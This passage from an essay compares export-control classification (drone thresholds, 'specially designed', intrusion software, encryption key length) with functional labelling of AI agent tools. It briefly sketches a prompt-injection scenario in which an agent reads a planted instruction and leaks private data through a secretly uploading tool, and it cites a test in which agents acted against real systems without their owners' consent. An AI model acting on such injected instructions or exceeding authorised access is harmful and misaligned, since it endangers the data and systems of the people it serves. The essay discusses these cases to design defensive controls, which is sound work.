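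Such a list is practical for four tools, since a person can review every set, but it quickly becomes impractical as the number of tools grows. The single-property tools in Zhao and colleagues' census could form more than 33 million different trios that complete the trifecta (472 × 391 × 180). With functional labels, a company needs one rule, plus a label for each tool. The company could shorten the list of names by sorting the tools into three groups, but those groups would be functional categories.

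The argument doesn't support every functional scheme. GovTech's and CAISI's categories leave out private data, so a company can't use them to express the trifecta. Useful labels have begun to appear elsewhere. The *WebMCPAnnotation interface* documentation for Puppeteer, a browser automation library, includes an `untrustedContent` hint for tools whose output may contain material from users or third parties.

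Combination rules also depend on accurate labels. If the company gave a "local tool" label to the PDF converter that secretly uploads files, the host would let an agent use it after reading both private data and a planted instruction. A rule that lists tools by name would fail too, because its author would have had no reason to include the converter.

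## How do export controls decide what an item is?

Export controls classify goods only partly by function. An entry on a dual-use list may depend on what an item does, how well it does it, what its developer designed it for and what it is made of. Separate rules cover who wants the item and why.

### The entry for drones

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) describes drones in entry 9A012. The 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion, one of ten categories, and the A for systems, equipment and components. Other letters stand for production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E), which here means technical information. The US list uses the same categories and letters. The drone entry and the entries linked to it have these elements:

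| Element | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Description | Unmanned aircraft designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's natural sight |
| Thresholds | Endurance of at least an hour, or of 30 to 60 minutes with the ability to handle strong gusts |
| Measurement rules | Endurance assumes a standard atmosphere at sea level with no wind; sight through glasses counts as natural |
| Related parts | Equipment for turning a manned aircraft into a listed drone; certain engines for flight above 15,240 metres |
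| Production equipment (9B010) | Equipment specially designed for making listed drones |
| Software (9D001, 9D002, 9D004.e) | Software specially designed or modified for developing, producing or operating them |
| Technology (9E001, 9E101.b) | Information for developing them and, if their range exceeds 300 km, for producing them |

The thresholds combine as follows, where E is the drone's maximum endurance and G is the strongest gust in which it is designed to take off and fly stably:

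beyond sight ∧ [(30 min ≤ E < 60 min ∧ G ≥ 46.3 km/h) ∨ E ≥ 60 min]

The entry covers a drone that can fly for an hour, however little wind it can handle, but not one that flies for 45 minutes and can handle gusts of only 40 km/h. The measurement rules help two engineers who test the same drone reach the same answer. Agent categories such as "official communication" have no comparable measurements, which helps explain why people label the same tool differently.

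The drone entry, 9A012, has no exclusions, but the related entry for aircraft sprayers, 9A350, does. Suppose a manufacturer exports a crop-spraying drone to a farmer, and the drone navigates by itself, flies for 25 minutes and carries 30 litres of pesticide. Its endurance is too short for 9A012, but entry 9A112 covers drones that can fly autonomously and have a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres. The sprayer may also fall under 9A350 if it can produce droplets with a median diameter below 50 micrometres at more than two litres a minute, unless it is demonstrably incapable of delivering biological agents as infectious aerosols. The farmer's purpose makes no difference to any of these tests, and the notes to 9A112 give pesticides for crop dusting as an example of an aerosol.

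Nobody can tell what some chips will do by inspecting them, and the same is true of an agent's shell. If a maker permanently programs a chip for one function in another piece of equipment, the chip generally takes that equipment's control status. If the maker can't determine that status, the chip's classification depends on its own technical parameters. A custom chip whose function is unknown needs a licence if it has more than 1,500 terminals, operates above 3 GHz or has a very short signal delay. Similarly, when nobody knows which commands a shell will run, a company could classify it by the files, credentials and network addresses it can reach.

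### "Specially designed"

Much of the drone entry depends on whether an item is "specially designed". The phrase is open to dispute because nearly every part of a controlled product was designed for that product. A broad reading would require a licence for every bolt in a fighter jet, while a narrow one would exempt a guidance component as soon as its maker found one civilian use for it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the country's dual-use controls. BIS's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) proposed wording that BIS's rules and the State Department's munitions rules could share as far as possible. The final definition took effect in October 2013. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes the definition as "catch-and-release", meaning that broad criteria catch an item and listed exclusions may then release it. The drafters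 avoided subjective tests, such as whether a part is "insignificant".

Under BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, there are two ways to catch an item:

- **a₁:** Its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance, characteristics or functions in the entry.
- **a₂:** It is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item.

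Six exclusions can release parts, accessories and software. In the table, "lightly controlled" means an item is unlisted or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lowest level of control.

| Exclusion | When it applies |
|---|---|
| b₁: Official ruling | The government has classified the part as unlisted, or in an entry that doesn't use the term "specially designed" |
| b₂: Simple hardware | The part is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or similar item named in the definition |
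| b₃: Ordinary use | An equivalent part is used in a lightly controlled product that has entered production |
| b₄: Mixed use | The developer knew the part would go into both controlled and lightly controlled products |
| b₅: General purpose | The developer had no particular product or type of product in mind |
| b₆: Ordinary purpose | The developer knew the part would go into unlisted products, either alone or along with products listed only for anti-terrorism reasons |

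In symbols, a part is specially designed if:

(a₁ ∨ a₂) ∧ ¬(b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ b₃ ∨ b₄ ∨ b₅ ∨ b₆)

For a finished product, only a₁ matters. BIS gives the example of testing a garage door opener against an entry for equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically. The opener could send a detonation signal, but it fails the test because its short range and simple encoding are not the properties the entry covers. A transmitter with a longer range, advanced encoding and signals specific to blasting caps would meet the test.

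Suppose a company takes a fuel pump from a lightly controlled aircraft in production and reshapes it to fit a military aircraft. The pump meets a₂, but exclusion b₃ releases it because only its fit has changed. If the company also increased the fuel flow, b₃ would no longer apply.

The definition is more precise than the phrase "specially designed" alone, but it isn't purely functional. Under b₃, a part developed for a weapon can lose that status once an ordinary product uses it, although the part hasn't changed. The last three exclusions require documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. Two identical parts that aren't yet used in any ordinary product could therefore be classified differently because only one developer kept its records. The definition also applies only in the United States.

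A company could borrow the catch-and-release structure for its agents' tools. It might label every tool that opens a network connection as "sends data outside the organisation", then remove the label from those that can contact only the company's own servers. It should not borrow the exclusions based on a developer's intentions, because the PDF converter would send a contract outside the company whatever its developer intended.

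### Inputs and outcomes

Green (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Export Classifications*, a student law journal article, that the US system classifies items by technical inputs when it should consider outcomes. His main example is entry 9A515, which covers satellites that can sense wavelengths beyond the near infrared. Weather satellites use this ability to see through cloud and smoke, while military satellites use it for night vision. Companies that export either kind face the same application process. Green says the process can take 40 to 90 days, which is too long for a country that needs help after a hurricane and expensive for a small firm. He proposes lighter controls for products whose design limits them to civilian uses.

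Some entries support the criticism more than others. The clearest example is a US entry for valves, which specifies a minimum size of 5 millimetres, a bellows seal and certain metals, but not what the valve is for. The UK entry for aircraft engines also covers engines that incorporate particular technologies, but it excludes those that have civil certification and are intended for non-military manned aircraft. Another UK entry excludes heat-resistant chips designed for civil cars or trains. The entry for rebreathers, a type of diving equipment, exempts one that a diver takes along for personal use, though the same device can need a licence if it is shipped as cargo.

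The drone entry doesn't fit Green's description well, because endurance is a measure of performance, not an ingredient. Even his satellite example concerns what the satellite can detect. His criticism is stronger if "outcome" means what the buyer eventually does with the item, which most entries don't cover. The government considers the buyer's intended use when it decides whether to grant a licence, and Green acknowledges that it often approves humanitarian exports to low-risk countries. His proposal would move part of that judgement into the classification.

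It would also require confidence that the buyer can't change the use. A satellite that monitors coral reefs could photograph a naval base. Green replies that software and commercial partnerships often prevent such changes in practice. But in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) call software controls that block use in forbidden circumstances "speculative".

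### Who does the classifying

The exporter normally classifies an item first. Under the instructions for the US munitions list in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), exporters match an item's "characteristics and functions" to a specific entry. If several entries fit, one that names the item takes precedence over one that covers unspecified parts. An exporter who finds no match turns to the Commerce Department's list. The exporter may have to apply the term "specially designed" three times, once under the State Department's version, once for military items on the Commerce list, and once for everything else on that list.

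An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS for an official classification. BIS replies with either an entry number or "EAR99", the designation for items that fall under the regulations but aren't on the list. An exporter can also ask for a ruling that a part shouldn't count as specially designed, but the Commerce, Defense and State Departments must all agree.

Prosecutors and courts may later examine the exporter's decision, and a violation can bring civil or criminal penalties. Exports of software and technical information are often harder to detect than exports of goods. SIPRI says investigators may need audits that use digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporting anything.

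The publisher of an MCP tool also labels its own product, but faces no such penalties under the protocol.

### Language models as classifiers

*Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines whether a language model could do some of this work for BIS. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few example items and a tool for looking up federal regulations. They assessed its answers qualitatively and didn't calculate an accuracy rate.

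The model combined list entries with definitions elsewhere in the regulations, converted units correctly and worked out what one item was from a description of its components. It identified an Nvidia circuit board for AI computing from a photograph alone, and correctly classified a chip-making machine from its name even though a researcher had mistyped the model number. But some questions made the task too easy. In one answer, the model wrote that the description gave exactly the measurements needed to apply a particular entry. A real exporter's data sheet would list those measurements among many irrelevant ones.

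The results show that a model can do the task in favourable conditions, but not how often it would make mistakes on difficult items. The difficult items matter because officials already know how to classify the products they see regularly. IAPS recommends a pilot at BIS and a benchmark that tests models from several companies on realistic documents and unusual items.

*ATLAS* (2025), an earlier benchmark, measured accuracy on the related task of assigning US tariff codes. A model adapted for the task got all ten digits right only 40% of the time. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because general models have improved greatly since then and tariff codes follow different rules from export controls.

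IAPS says that a model used to classify items must make no errors, and that human review would save no time because checking a classification takes as much work as making one. It concludes that the model must be at least as reliable as a licensing officer, but that is the same as making no errors only if officers never make mistakes. Checking might also be quicker than IAPS assumes if the model shows which measurement meets which threshold, although a reviewer would still have to look for entries the model missed.

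### Controls on unlisted items

A list can't cover every item that could help someone build a weapon. Ordinary pumps, computers and software can be useful to a missile programme, but requiring a licence for every sale would be impractical. Catch-all controls apply to such items based on their end use or end user.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, dates the US versions to the early 1990s. They apply when an exporter knows that an item will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles or certain drones. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, and an exporter can't escape the rule by deliberately avoiding the facts. Anyone who notices a "red flag", an abnormal circumstance that suggests a forbidden use, must resolve it before going ahead. BIS can also tell a company that a particular transaction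 needs a licence, even if the company suspected nothing.

Related US rules apply to people's activities, whatever items they use. An American who helps a foreign group develop a biological weapon needs authorisation even if all the software involved is foreign or open source. A control list can't regulate activities in this way because it has to start from an item.

CSET notes that these broad powers don't cover work on unlisted technology when nobody knows of a weapons use and BIS has given no warning. They also don't cover activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreigners.

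Catch-all controls give exporters less certainty than lists do. A manufacturer can measure a drone's endurance in a laboratory, but it has to investigate the customer to find out how the drone will be used, and the customer may lie.

A government can reduce the uncertainty by publishing a more specific rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply significant computing power to companies based in certain countries of concern. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because their functions pose less of a threat. This exemption also depends on function, but on the function of the customer's system rather than that of the chips, which may be identical in both cases.

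### Applying the rules to AI models

An AI model can fall under a list entry as software or as technology. It counts as controlled technology only if it is peculiarly responsible for a listed item's controlled performance or functions. SIPRI suggests looking for evidence at each stage of a model's development:

- **Basic algorithms** usually fail the test because they have so many uses, even if the finished model is controlled.
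- **Training data** says little about purpose while it is raw, but selecting and labelling it can reveal what the developer wants the model to do.
- **The trained model** may give a listed item a particular ability, which is the strongest evidence that a control applies.

By this reasoning, a model trained on a manufacturer's own flight data to steer a listed drone would be fairly easy to classify, while a general-purpose model the manufacturer bought off the shelf would be much harder. Material in the public domain is generally exempt, which removes many open-source models from the lists.

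SIPRI describes catch-all controls as applying to unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. They don't cover many other military uses. SIPRI proposes that governments extend the controls to more high-risk destinations and users, and state which uses of AI should trigger them, such as fully autonomous weapons. It also suggests adding sensitive systems such as facial recognition to the control lists, but warns that trying to control every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

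Such powers can create a lot of uncertainty. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

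According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. But it called a worldwide requirement "without precedent", since the requirement applied to every foreign person regardless of country or use. The order also treated remote access to a model as an export, although BIS had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

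The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government doesn't publish such letters. Other AI developers therefore couldn't tell which features of a model might lead to the same treatment.

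Purpose also matters for the sales agent, on a much smaller scale. The agent might send the customer list to a manager who is planning next week's calls, or to one who has accepted a job with a rival and wants to take the list along. The tool, data and functional category are the same in both cases, so function alone can't determine whether the company wants the message sent. The company would need something closer to an end-use control, such as a permission tied to the current task, or a rule that pauses an otherwise permitted tool call when there is a red flag. If that rule relies on vague suspicions, though, it may also delay the first manager's legitimate request.

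## What happened when software was controlled by what it does?

Two export controls on software are the closest precedents for sorting an agent's tools by function. One covers tools for breaking into computers, which the Wassenaar Arrangement's members added to their dual-use list in December 2013. The other covers encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Both were at first broad enough to include software that people use to protect themselves, and governments spent years narrowing them.

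### The definition of intrusion software

Britain and France proposed the 2013 control to protect human rights. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance technology, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), a joint submission with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and three other groups. Access Now gives FinFisher and Hacking Team as examples of the intended targets. Both companies made software for getting into computers and phones remotely.

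The drafters had to describe such products without naming them, and they chose the term "intrusion software". BIS still uses the 2013 definition, which has two parts. A program must meet at least one condition in each row:

| Part | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| What its developer designed or modified it to get past | It avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls | It defeats protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing |
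| What it does | It extracts data, or changes system or user data | It changes a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside |

In symbols, a program is intrusion software if:

(avoids monitoring ∨ defeats protection) ∧ (takes or changes data ∨ redirects a program)

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run virtual machines), copy-protection software, and programs for tracking or recovering equipment. Spyware that hides from a phone's antivirus software and copies the owner's messages clearly meets both parts of the definition.

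### Ordinary software that fits the description

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, objected that the definition describes techniques engineers use every day. They gave these examples:

| Software | What it does | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Detours, a Microsoft library | Rewrites another program's code in memory to intercept its functions | Debugging, monitoring and security patches |
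| BlackIce, an early Windows firewall | Changed the way Windows runs in order to install itself | Protecting a personal computer |
| Hot-patching software | Searches memory for the parts of a running program | Repairing a server without stopping it |
| Jailbreaking software | Escapes a phone's sandbox, in one case through a flaw in its browser | Letting owners change their own phones |
| Browser add-ons | Mix outside instructions with the browser's own code | Adding features |

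Browser add-ons are one of the weaker examples. An add-on changes how a browser runs, but through an interface that the browser's makers provide for this purpose. Most add-ons therefore don't evade or defeat anything, and meet only the second part of the definition.

Hot-patching, which means repairing a program while it runs, is a better example. Many systems load the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker can't easily find them. Hot-patching software has to find those parts, which arguably defeats a protective countermeasure, and it then makes the program run new instructions. An attack could take the same technical steps. The server's owner wants the repair and not the attack, but the definition doesn't mention the owner's wishes.

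The list of exclusions is of limited help because it names whole products, while engineers also build and share components. A debugger, for example, contains a module that interrupts another program at chosen points. Bratus and colleagues suggested that if someone released this module without a graphical interface, a judge might not accept it as a debugger. The module could then lose the exclusion even though its code was the same.

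### Controlling the tools around it

Wassenaar's members used the definition of intrusion software to describe the items they listed: systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The list also covered the software and technology needed to make those systems, but not intrusion software itself. The platform that a police force used to install and operate spyware was therefore a listed item, while the spyware on a victim's phone was not.

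Bratus and colleagues thought this design was meant to protect researchers, who need to send each other samples of malicious software. They agreed with the aim but thought the design would fail, partly because researchers need to share more than samples. In a comment to the US government, Bratus (2015) explained that they also exchange methods for producing attacks, because they need to know how a whole class of attacks works to defend against it. The control covered those methods and the tools that automate them.

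Defenders also use tools that handle malicious software. A malware sandbox runs a captured program and communicates with it to see what it does. Training courses and hacking competitions have students attack deliberately vulnerable programs. Cisco released a tool that exploited a flaw in TeslaCrypt, a program that locks files and demands payment, so that victims could recover their files. Bratus read the control as covering software specially designed to deliver or communicate with any of these. BIS had said that the only defensive products it knew to be affected were those for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

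Another problem was where to draw the line between a program and the tools that create it. As software develops, engineers move functions out of individual programs into shared libraries, and then into tools that write the code automatically. Bratus and colleagues pointed out that a function that wasn't controlled could become part of a controlled tool this way. The controls might have restricted automatic exploit generation, for example. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a system that generates one proves that attackers could use the flaw, which helps a company decide what to fix first. But such a system also fits the description of a controlled tool, because it generates intrusion software.

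The two-step design let a researcher privately send an exploit to a foreign software company without a licence, as BIS later confirmed. But it only moved the overbreadth from the programs to the tools around them. Access Now also blamed some of the public confusion on keeping the definition separate from the list of controlled items.

### The US proposal of 2015

The European Union's version of the control came into force at the end of 2014 (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, 2019). BIS published a US proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions.

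The proposal listed penetration-testing products as controlled items and unpublished research on exploiting computers as controlled technology. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It also planned to withhold an existing exception for mass-market software.

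BIS asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research, and many people answered that it would. The public docket lists 264 comments, though BIS later put the number at almost 300. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups the main objections into three: the entries covered more than their drafters intended, the licences would burden legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple security research.

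Some consequences would have been perverse. Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software but needs a US licence to warn the company. An attack victim might also have needed a licence to show an infected device to a foreign specialist. Bratus worried about his own graduate students, many of whom were foreign, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export.

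BIS tried to resolve the doubts by publishing 32 answers to common questions. It said exporters could freely share information about a flaw and its causes, but would need a licence for information required to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit. Bratus replied that the two are hard to separate. Software companies prioritize flaws that attackers can reliably exploit despite existing protections, so the rule would have controlled the most useful findings.

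The same proposal covered systems for monitoring internet traffic across a city or country, and these drew far fewer comments. According to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), the entry for these systems covers a product only if it taps into a major network, extracts large amounts of data, searches the data for personal information and maps the relationships between users. A company firewall also examines traffic, but it lacks several of these features. Requiring many features at once makes a functional description narrower, though a manufacturer might escape it by leaving one out. US rules partly guard against this by forbidding the export of equipment that the exporter intends to be combined into a listed system.

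### The case for the control

Anderson and the civil-society groups wanted to keep the control but apply it more narrowly. Documents leaked from Hacking Team in 2015 showed that its clients included Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. The groups argued that a licence requirement would let officials review such sales, punish companies that evaded the review, and learn more about a secretive industry even when they approved a sale.

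The groups thought much of the excess breadth came from the US version of the control. The Wassenaar text exempted mass-market and public-domain software, but BIS had proposed to drop the mass-market exemption. The groups asked BIS to restore that exemption, to authorise most exports of penetration-testing tools to private users, and to control technology for developing intrusion software only if it was going to a government or was meant for military or police use. These changes would have made the control depend less on what the software does and more on who receives it.

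That would have only partly addressed the security industry's complaints. In *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Hinck (2018) reports that companies such as Symantec and FireEye also objected to the Wassenaar definition itself.

Bratus and colleagues wanted a different function altogether. They argued that surveillance depends on getting data out of a device, so governments should control "exfiltration software". Under their definition, this is software designed to transmit data that it did not create, or anything derived from such data, unless one of these conditions holds:

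- The data's creator has given informed permission.
- A user or administrator of the computer has given informed permission.
- The computer's own systems supply the data as part of routine and expected behaviour.

A second clause covers software that sends data out of a network when nobody in charge of that network directed its installation or operation.

This definition describes the harm more closely, and it would exempt hot-patching software and most debuggers. It also requires more judgement. Two copies of the same program could be classified differently if only one asked clearly for permission, and people could disagree about which behaviour is "routine and expected". The sales company would face similar questions if it forbade its agent to send data outside the organisation without permission, but could answer them more easily because it can record who gave permission for what.

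### Renegotiation and the 2021 rule

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal. In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry groups that the United States would ask Wassenaar to delete the intrusion software controls entirely. The other members did not agree to narrower language that December, but they accepted three changes a year later:

- **Command and control:** The entries now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, where they had covered tools for operating or communicating with it.
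- **Updates:** The software entry excludes programs that only provide updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them.
- **Research and response:** The technology entries exclude "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response".

The new wording helps malware sandboxes, which communicate with malicious software but don't usually command it. The other two changes depend on facts outside the software. An update is exempt only if the owner authorises it. Information about a flaw is exempt only if it is sent to someone responsible for fixing the flaw, and for that purpose. The same document can therefore be controlled technology when a researcher sends it to one person but not when she sends it to another. The definition of intrusion software did not change, and Hinck noted that it could still cover legitimate tools used for other purposes.

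BIS updated the US list in October 2018 but left these entries out. It finally added them in a rule of 21 October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule came with a new exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send listed items to most destinations without a licence. The main restrictions on the exception are:

| Factor | When the exception is unavailable |
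|---|---|
| Destination | The country is under a US embargo or similar sanctions |
| Government customer | The government belongs to a listed group of countries, with a few exceptions for investigations and incident response |
| Private customer | The customer is in a narrower group of countries, unless it is a bank, insurer, hospital or US subsidiary, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
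| Use | The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect data or systems without authorisation from their owner, operator or administrator |

The last row applies to every customer. Unlike the 2013 definition, it separates a hot patch from an attack, based on whether the person in charge of the system agreed. Like the catch-all controls, it depends on what the exporter knows about the customer.

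BIS's answers to exporters' questions show that details can determine whether a company needs a licence. A company can often train a foreign partner's security staff without one, even if the training involves listed software. It needs a licence if a few officials from certain governments will also attend and receive the software. The exclusions can cover training people to find and repair flaws, but not training them to exploit the same flaws for an attack.

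The new rule drew only 12 comments. Some argued that the exclusions were still too narrow because researchers share information to prevent future attacks as well as to fix known flaws. According to the Federal Register (2022), BIS kept the exclusions unchanged because it thought much of this information was outside the control. It said, for example, that researchers could freely describe attackers' tactics or identify products they believed to be vulnerable.

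### What the control has achieved

The evidence that the revised control costs little is stronger than the evidence that it protects anyone. BIS expected 170 additional licence applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520 a year, assuming 29.6 minutes per application at $30 an hour. That figure leaves out the harder work of deciding whether a product needs a licence. One company called it a gross underestimate, though no commenter offered another estimate.

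Hinck reported in 2018 that revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued after the EU adopted the control, which suggests that the listing did not end the trade. The control may still have had some effect, because some of the sales may have come earlier and nobody knows how many there would have been without it. A licence requirement also doesn't stop sales that a government is willing to approve, and Anderson acknowledged that companies outside Wassenaar countries could still supply repressive governments. The human rights case for the control is strong, but these records don't show whether it has reduced the number of dissidents with spyware on their phones.

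### Encryption

For much of the twentieth century, the United States treated encryption as a military technology. From 1993 to 1996, federal investigators examined whether Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had exported munitions without a licence. In November 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security still cites the order as part of the legal basis for its rules.

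The transfer changed which department handled the exports, but officials still had to separate sensitive products from ordinary ones, and they relied mainly on key length. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all, and a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as a 40-bit key. In the mid-1990s, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys fairly easily. After the transfer, they could also export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to building systems that would let the authorities recover keys.

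In 1998, Wassenaar's members set general key-length limits of 56 bits for common types of encryption and 64 bits for mass-market products. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) says that the United States and its technology industry had asked for shorter keys to remain uncontrolled.

Key length is much easier to measure than whether a program "defeats" a protective countermeasure. But it shows only how well a product protects data, not whose data it protects, and a bank needs keys as strong as a criminal's. As evidence grew that weak encryption was insecure, it became harder to defend a limit that allowed only weak products to be exported. The EU abolished most controls on encryption trade between its members in 2000, and the Clinton administration then relaxed its rules for exports to the EU and several other Western countries.

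Bratus and colleagues argued that the controls had done lasting damage by then, because the internet's main protocols developed without encryption at their core. This is plausible, but slow computers and a lack of demand may also have discouraged the use of encryption, so it is hard to know how much of the delay the export rules caused.

### When nearly everything contains encryption

In 2015, Anderson described encryption as quickly becoming a standard feature of all modern software. File storage services, messaging apps and the major operating systems offered it, and the US government had required encryption on its own websites. The number of products that might fall under the encryption controls was growing fast, though few had anything to do with espionage.

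"Contains encryption" was once a useful category because few products did, and many of those were for governments, armies or banks. As encryption spread, the category remained accurate but stopped separating the products officials wanted to examine from the rest. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 products deserve a closer look, and that all 5 contain encryption. If 50 products contain it in total, officials can skip the other 950, but if 990 contain it, they can skip only 10.

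Wassenaar's members therefore added a test in 2009 based on a product's primary function, and the United States adopted it in 2010. In simplified form, the test releases a product if:

primary function ∉ {security, computing, communications, networking} ∧ encryption only supports the primary function

A washing machine that encrypts its connection to the manufacturer passes the test because its primary function is washing clothes, while a messaging app fails because its primary function is sending and receiving information. Drafters later built the same idea into the wording of the main encryption entry. Harmless products such as phones, laptops and network equipment still fail the test, but companies export many of them under licence exceptions or the lighter rules for mass-market goods.

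Penetration-testing tools show a limitation of the test. Anderson argued that encryption is largely incidental in tools such as Metasploit, which people buy to test networks rather than to send secret messages. But these tools fail the test however minor their encryption is, because their primary function is security. BIS classifies such a tool as an encryption item as long as its controlled encryption is present and usable. If the manufacturer removes the encryption, the tool may fall under the intrusion software entry instead, although its ability to attack a network hasn't changed.

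This overlap created a loophole in the 2021 rule. The new exception for cybersecurity exports didn't allow a sale if the exporter knew that someone would use the item on a system without authorisation, but the older exception for encryption had no such condition. An exporter could have added encryption to a hacking tool, reclassified it as an encryption item and avoided the condition. BIS closed the loophole in May 2022 by adding the same condition to the encryption exception for the relevant tools. When a product fits two functional categories, exporters can easily avoid a condition that applies to only one of them.

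### Applying the lesson to "runs code"

Attackers and defenders both redirect programs and encrypt data. A category based on a function they share needs a list of exclusions, a test of the product's primary function, or a condition about purpose to separate them. Attackers and defenders also share many of the functions in an agent's permissions.

Take "runs code", which appears in both GovTech's and CAISI's lists. Read literally, it covers far more than a shell. A database tool runs the queries it receives, a browser runs scripts from the pages it opens, and a spreadsheet tool may run macros. If the sales company forbade its agent every tool that runs code, the agent couldn't prepare the Monday report. If it allowed them all, the permission would exclude almost nothing. The company could borrow any of the three remedies:

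| Remedy | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Forbid running code, except for a chart script that an administrator has reviewed | Each new or edited script needs another review |
| Primary-function test | Exempt a tool if running code only supports another function, such as looking up sales records | An attacker may misuse the secondary function |
| Purpose condition | Allow code to affect a system only if the system's owner has authorised it | The host can't tell the agent's purpose from a command |

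Exclusions suit the sales agent, which runs the same script every week, but they would work badly for a coding agent because nobody can list in advance all the useful ways to combine software. Bratus and colleagues made the same point about debuggers.

The primary-function test is riskier for agents than for exports. The encryption in a washing machine is unlikely to help a foreign army, but a spreadsheet macro with network access could upload the customer list, whatever the tool is mainly for. The company would have to enforce the second half of the test, which limits the feature to supporting the primary function. It could give a database tool a read-only account, and turn off a spreadsheet tool's macros or run them without a network connection. A shell has no primary function to test, so it would stay in the "runs code" category.

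A purpose condition is the most flexible remedy, and BIS's wording makes it easier to apply than it first appears. The condition in the US rule depends on whether the person in charge of a system has authorised what someone will do to it, so nobody has to judge the customer's motives. A company can record the authorisation in advance and have a host or network filter check it.

Suppose the sales company also has a security agent that tests its servers by attacking them. The agent might run exactly the same code against the company's own server and a supplier's, so no label on the code could distinguish the two attacks. The company could distinguish them by listing the servers whose owners have agreed to the tests and having the network filter block connections to all others. This would directly address a risk seen in AISI's cybersecurity test, where agents with permission to use the internet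 acted against real systems without their owners' consent.

The company could then replace "runs code" with a different entry for each agent. The sales agent could run code only inside its sandbox. The security agent could run attack tools, but only against servers on the approved list.

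## How do numerical thresholds age, and how are they designed around?

Governments can also narrow a broad functional category with a threshold, as they did with drone endurance and encryption key length. Every computer runs code, but export officials want to review only those "powerful enough for weapons design", so they define that phrase with a performance figure. The figure goes out of date as technology improves, and manufacturers and buyers learn to stay just below it.

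### From a purpose to a number

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that China was using such chips to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its citizens. These concerns are about the buyer's purpose, which can't be determined from the chip. The bureau added that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it harder to tell what an item is for, which weakens any control that depends on the exporter knowing this.

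A threshold avoids this problem, but choosing the number is hard. A 1998 study for the US Defense and Commerce Departments identified 172 military applications that had run on computers below the limit the government later chose, and many other military tasks could run on almost any computer. No threshold cleanly separates weapons design from ordinary work, so lowering it catches more military uses but also more ordinary customers.

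### The rising limit on computers

From 1993, US officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, notes that a higher rating indicates greater raw performance but not how fast a computer will complete a particular task.

The government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had about 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Its limit for civilian buyers rose quickly:

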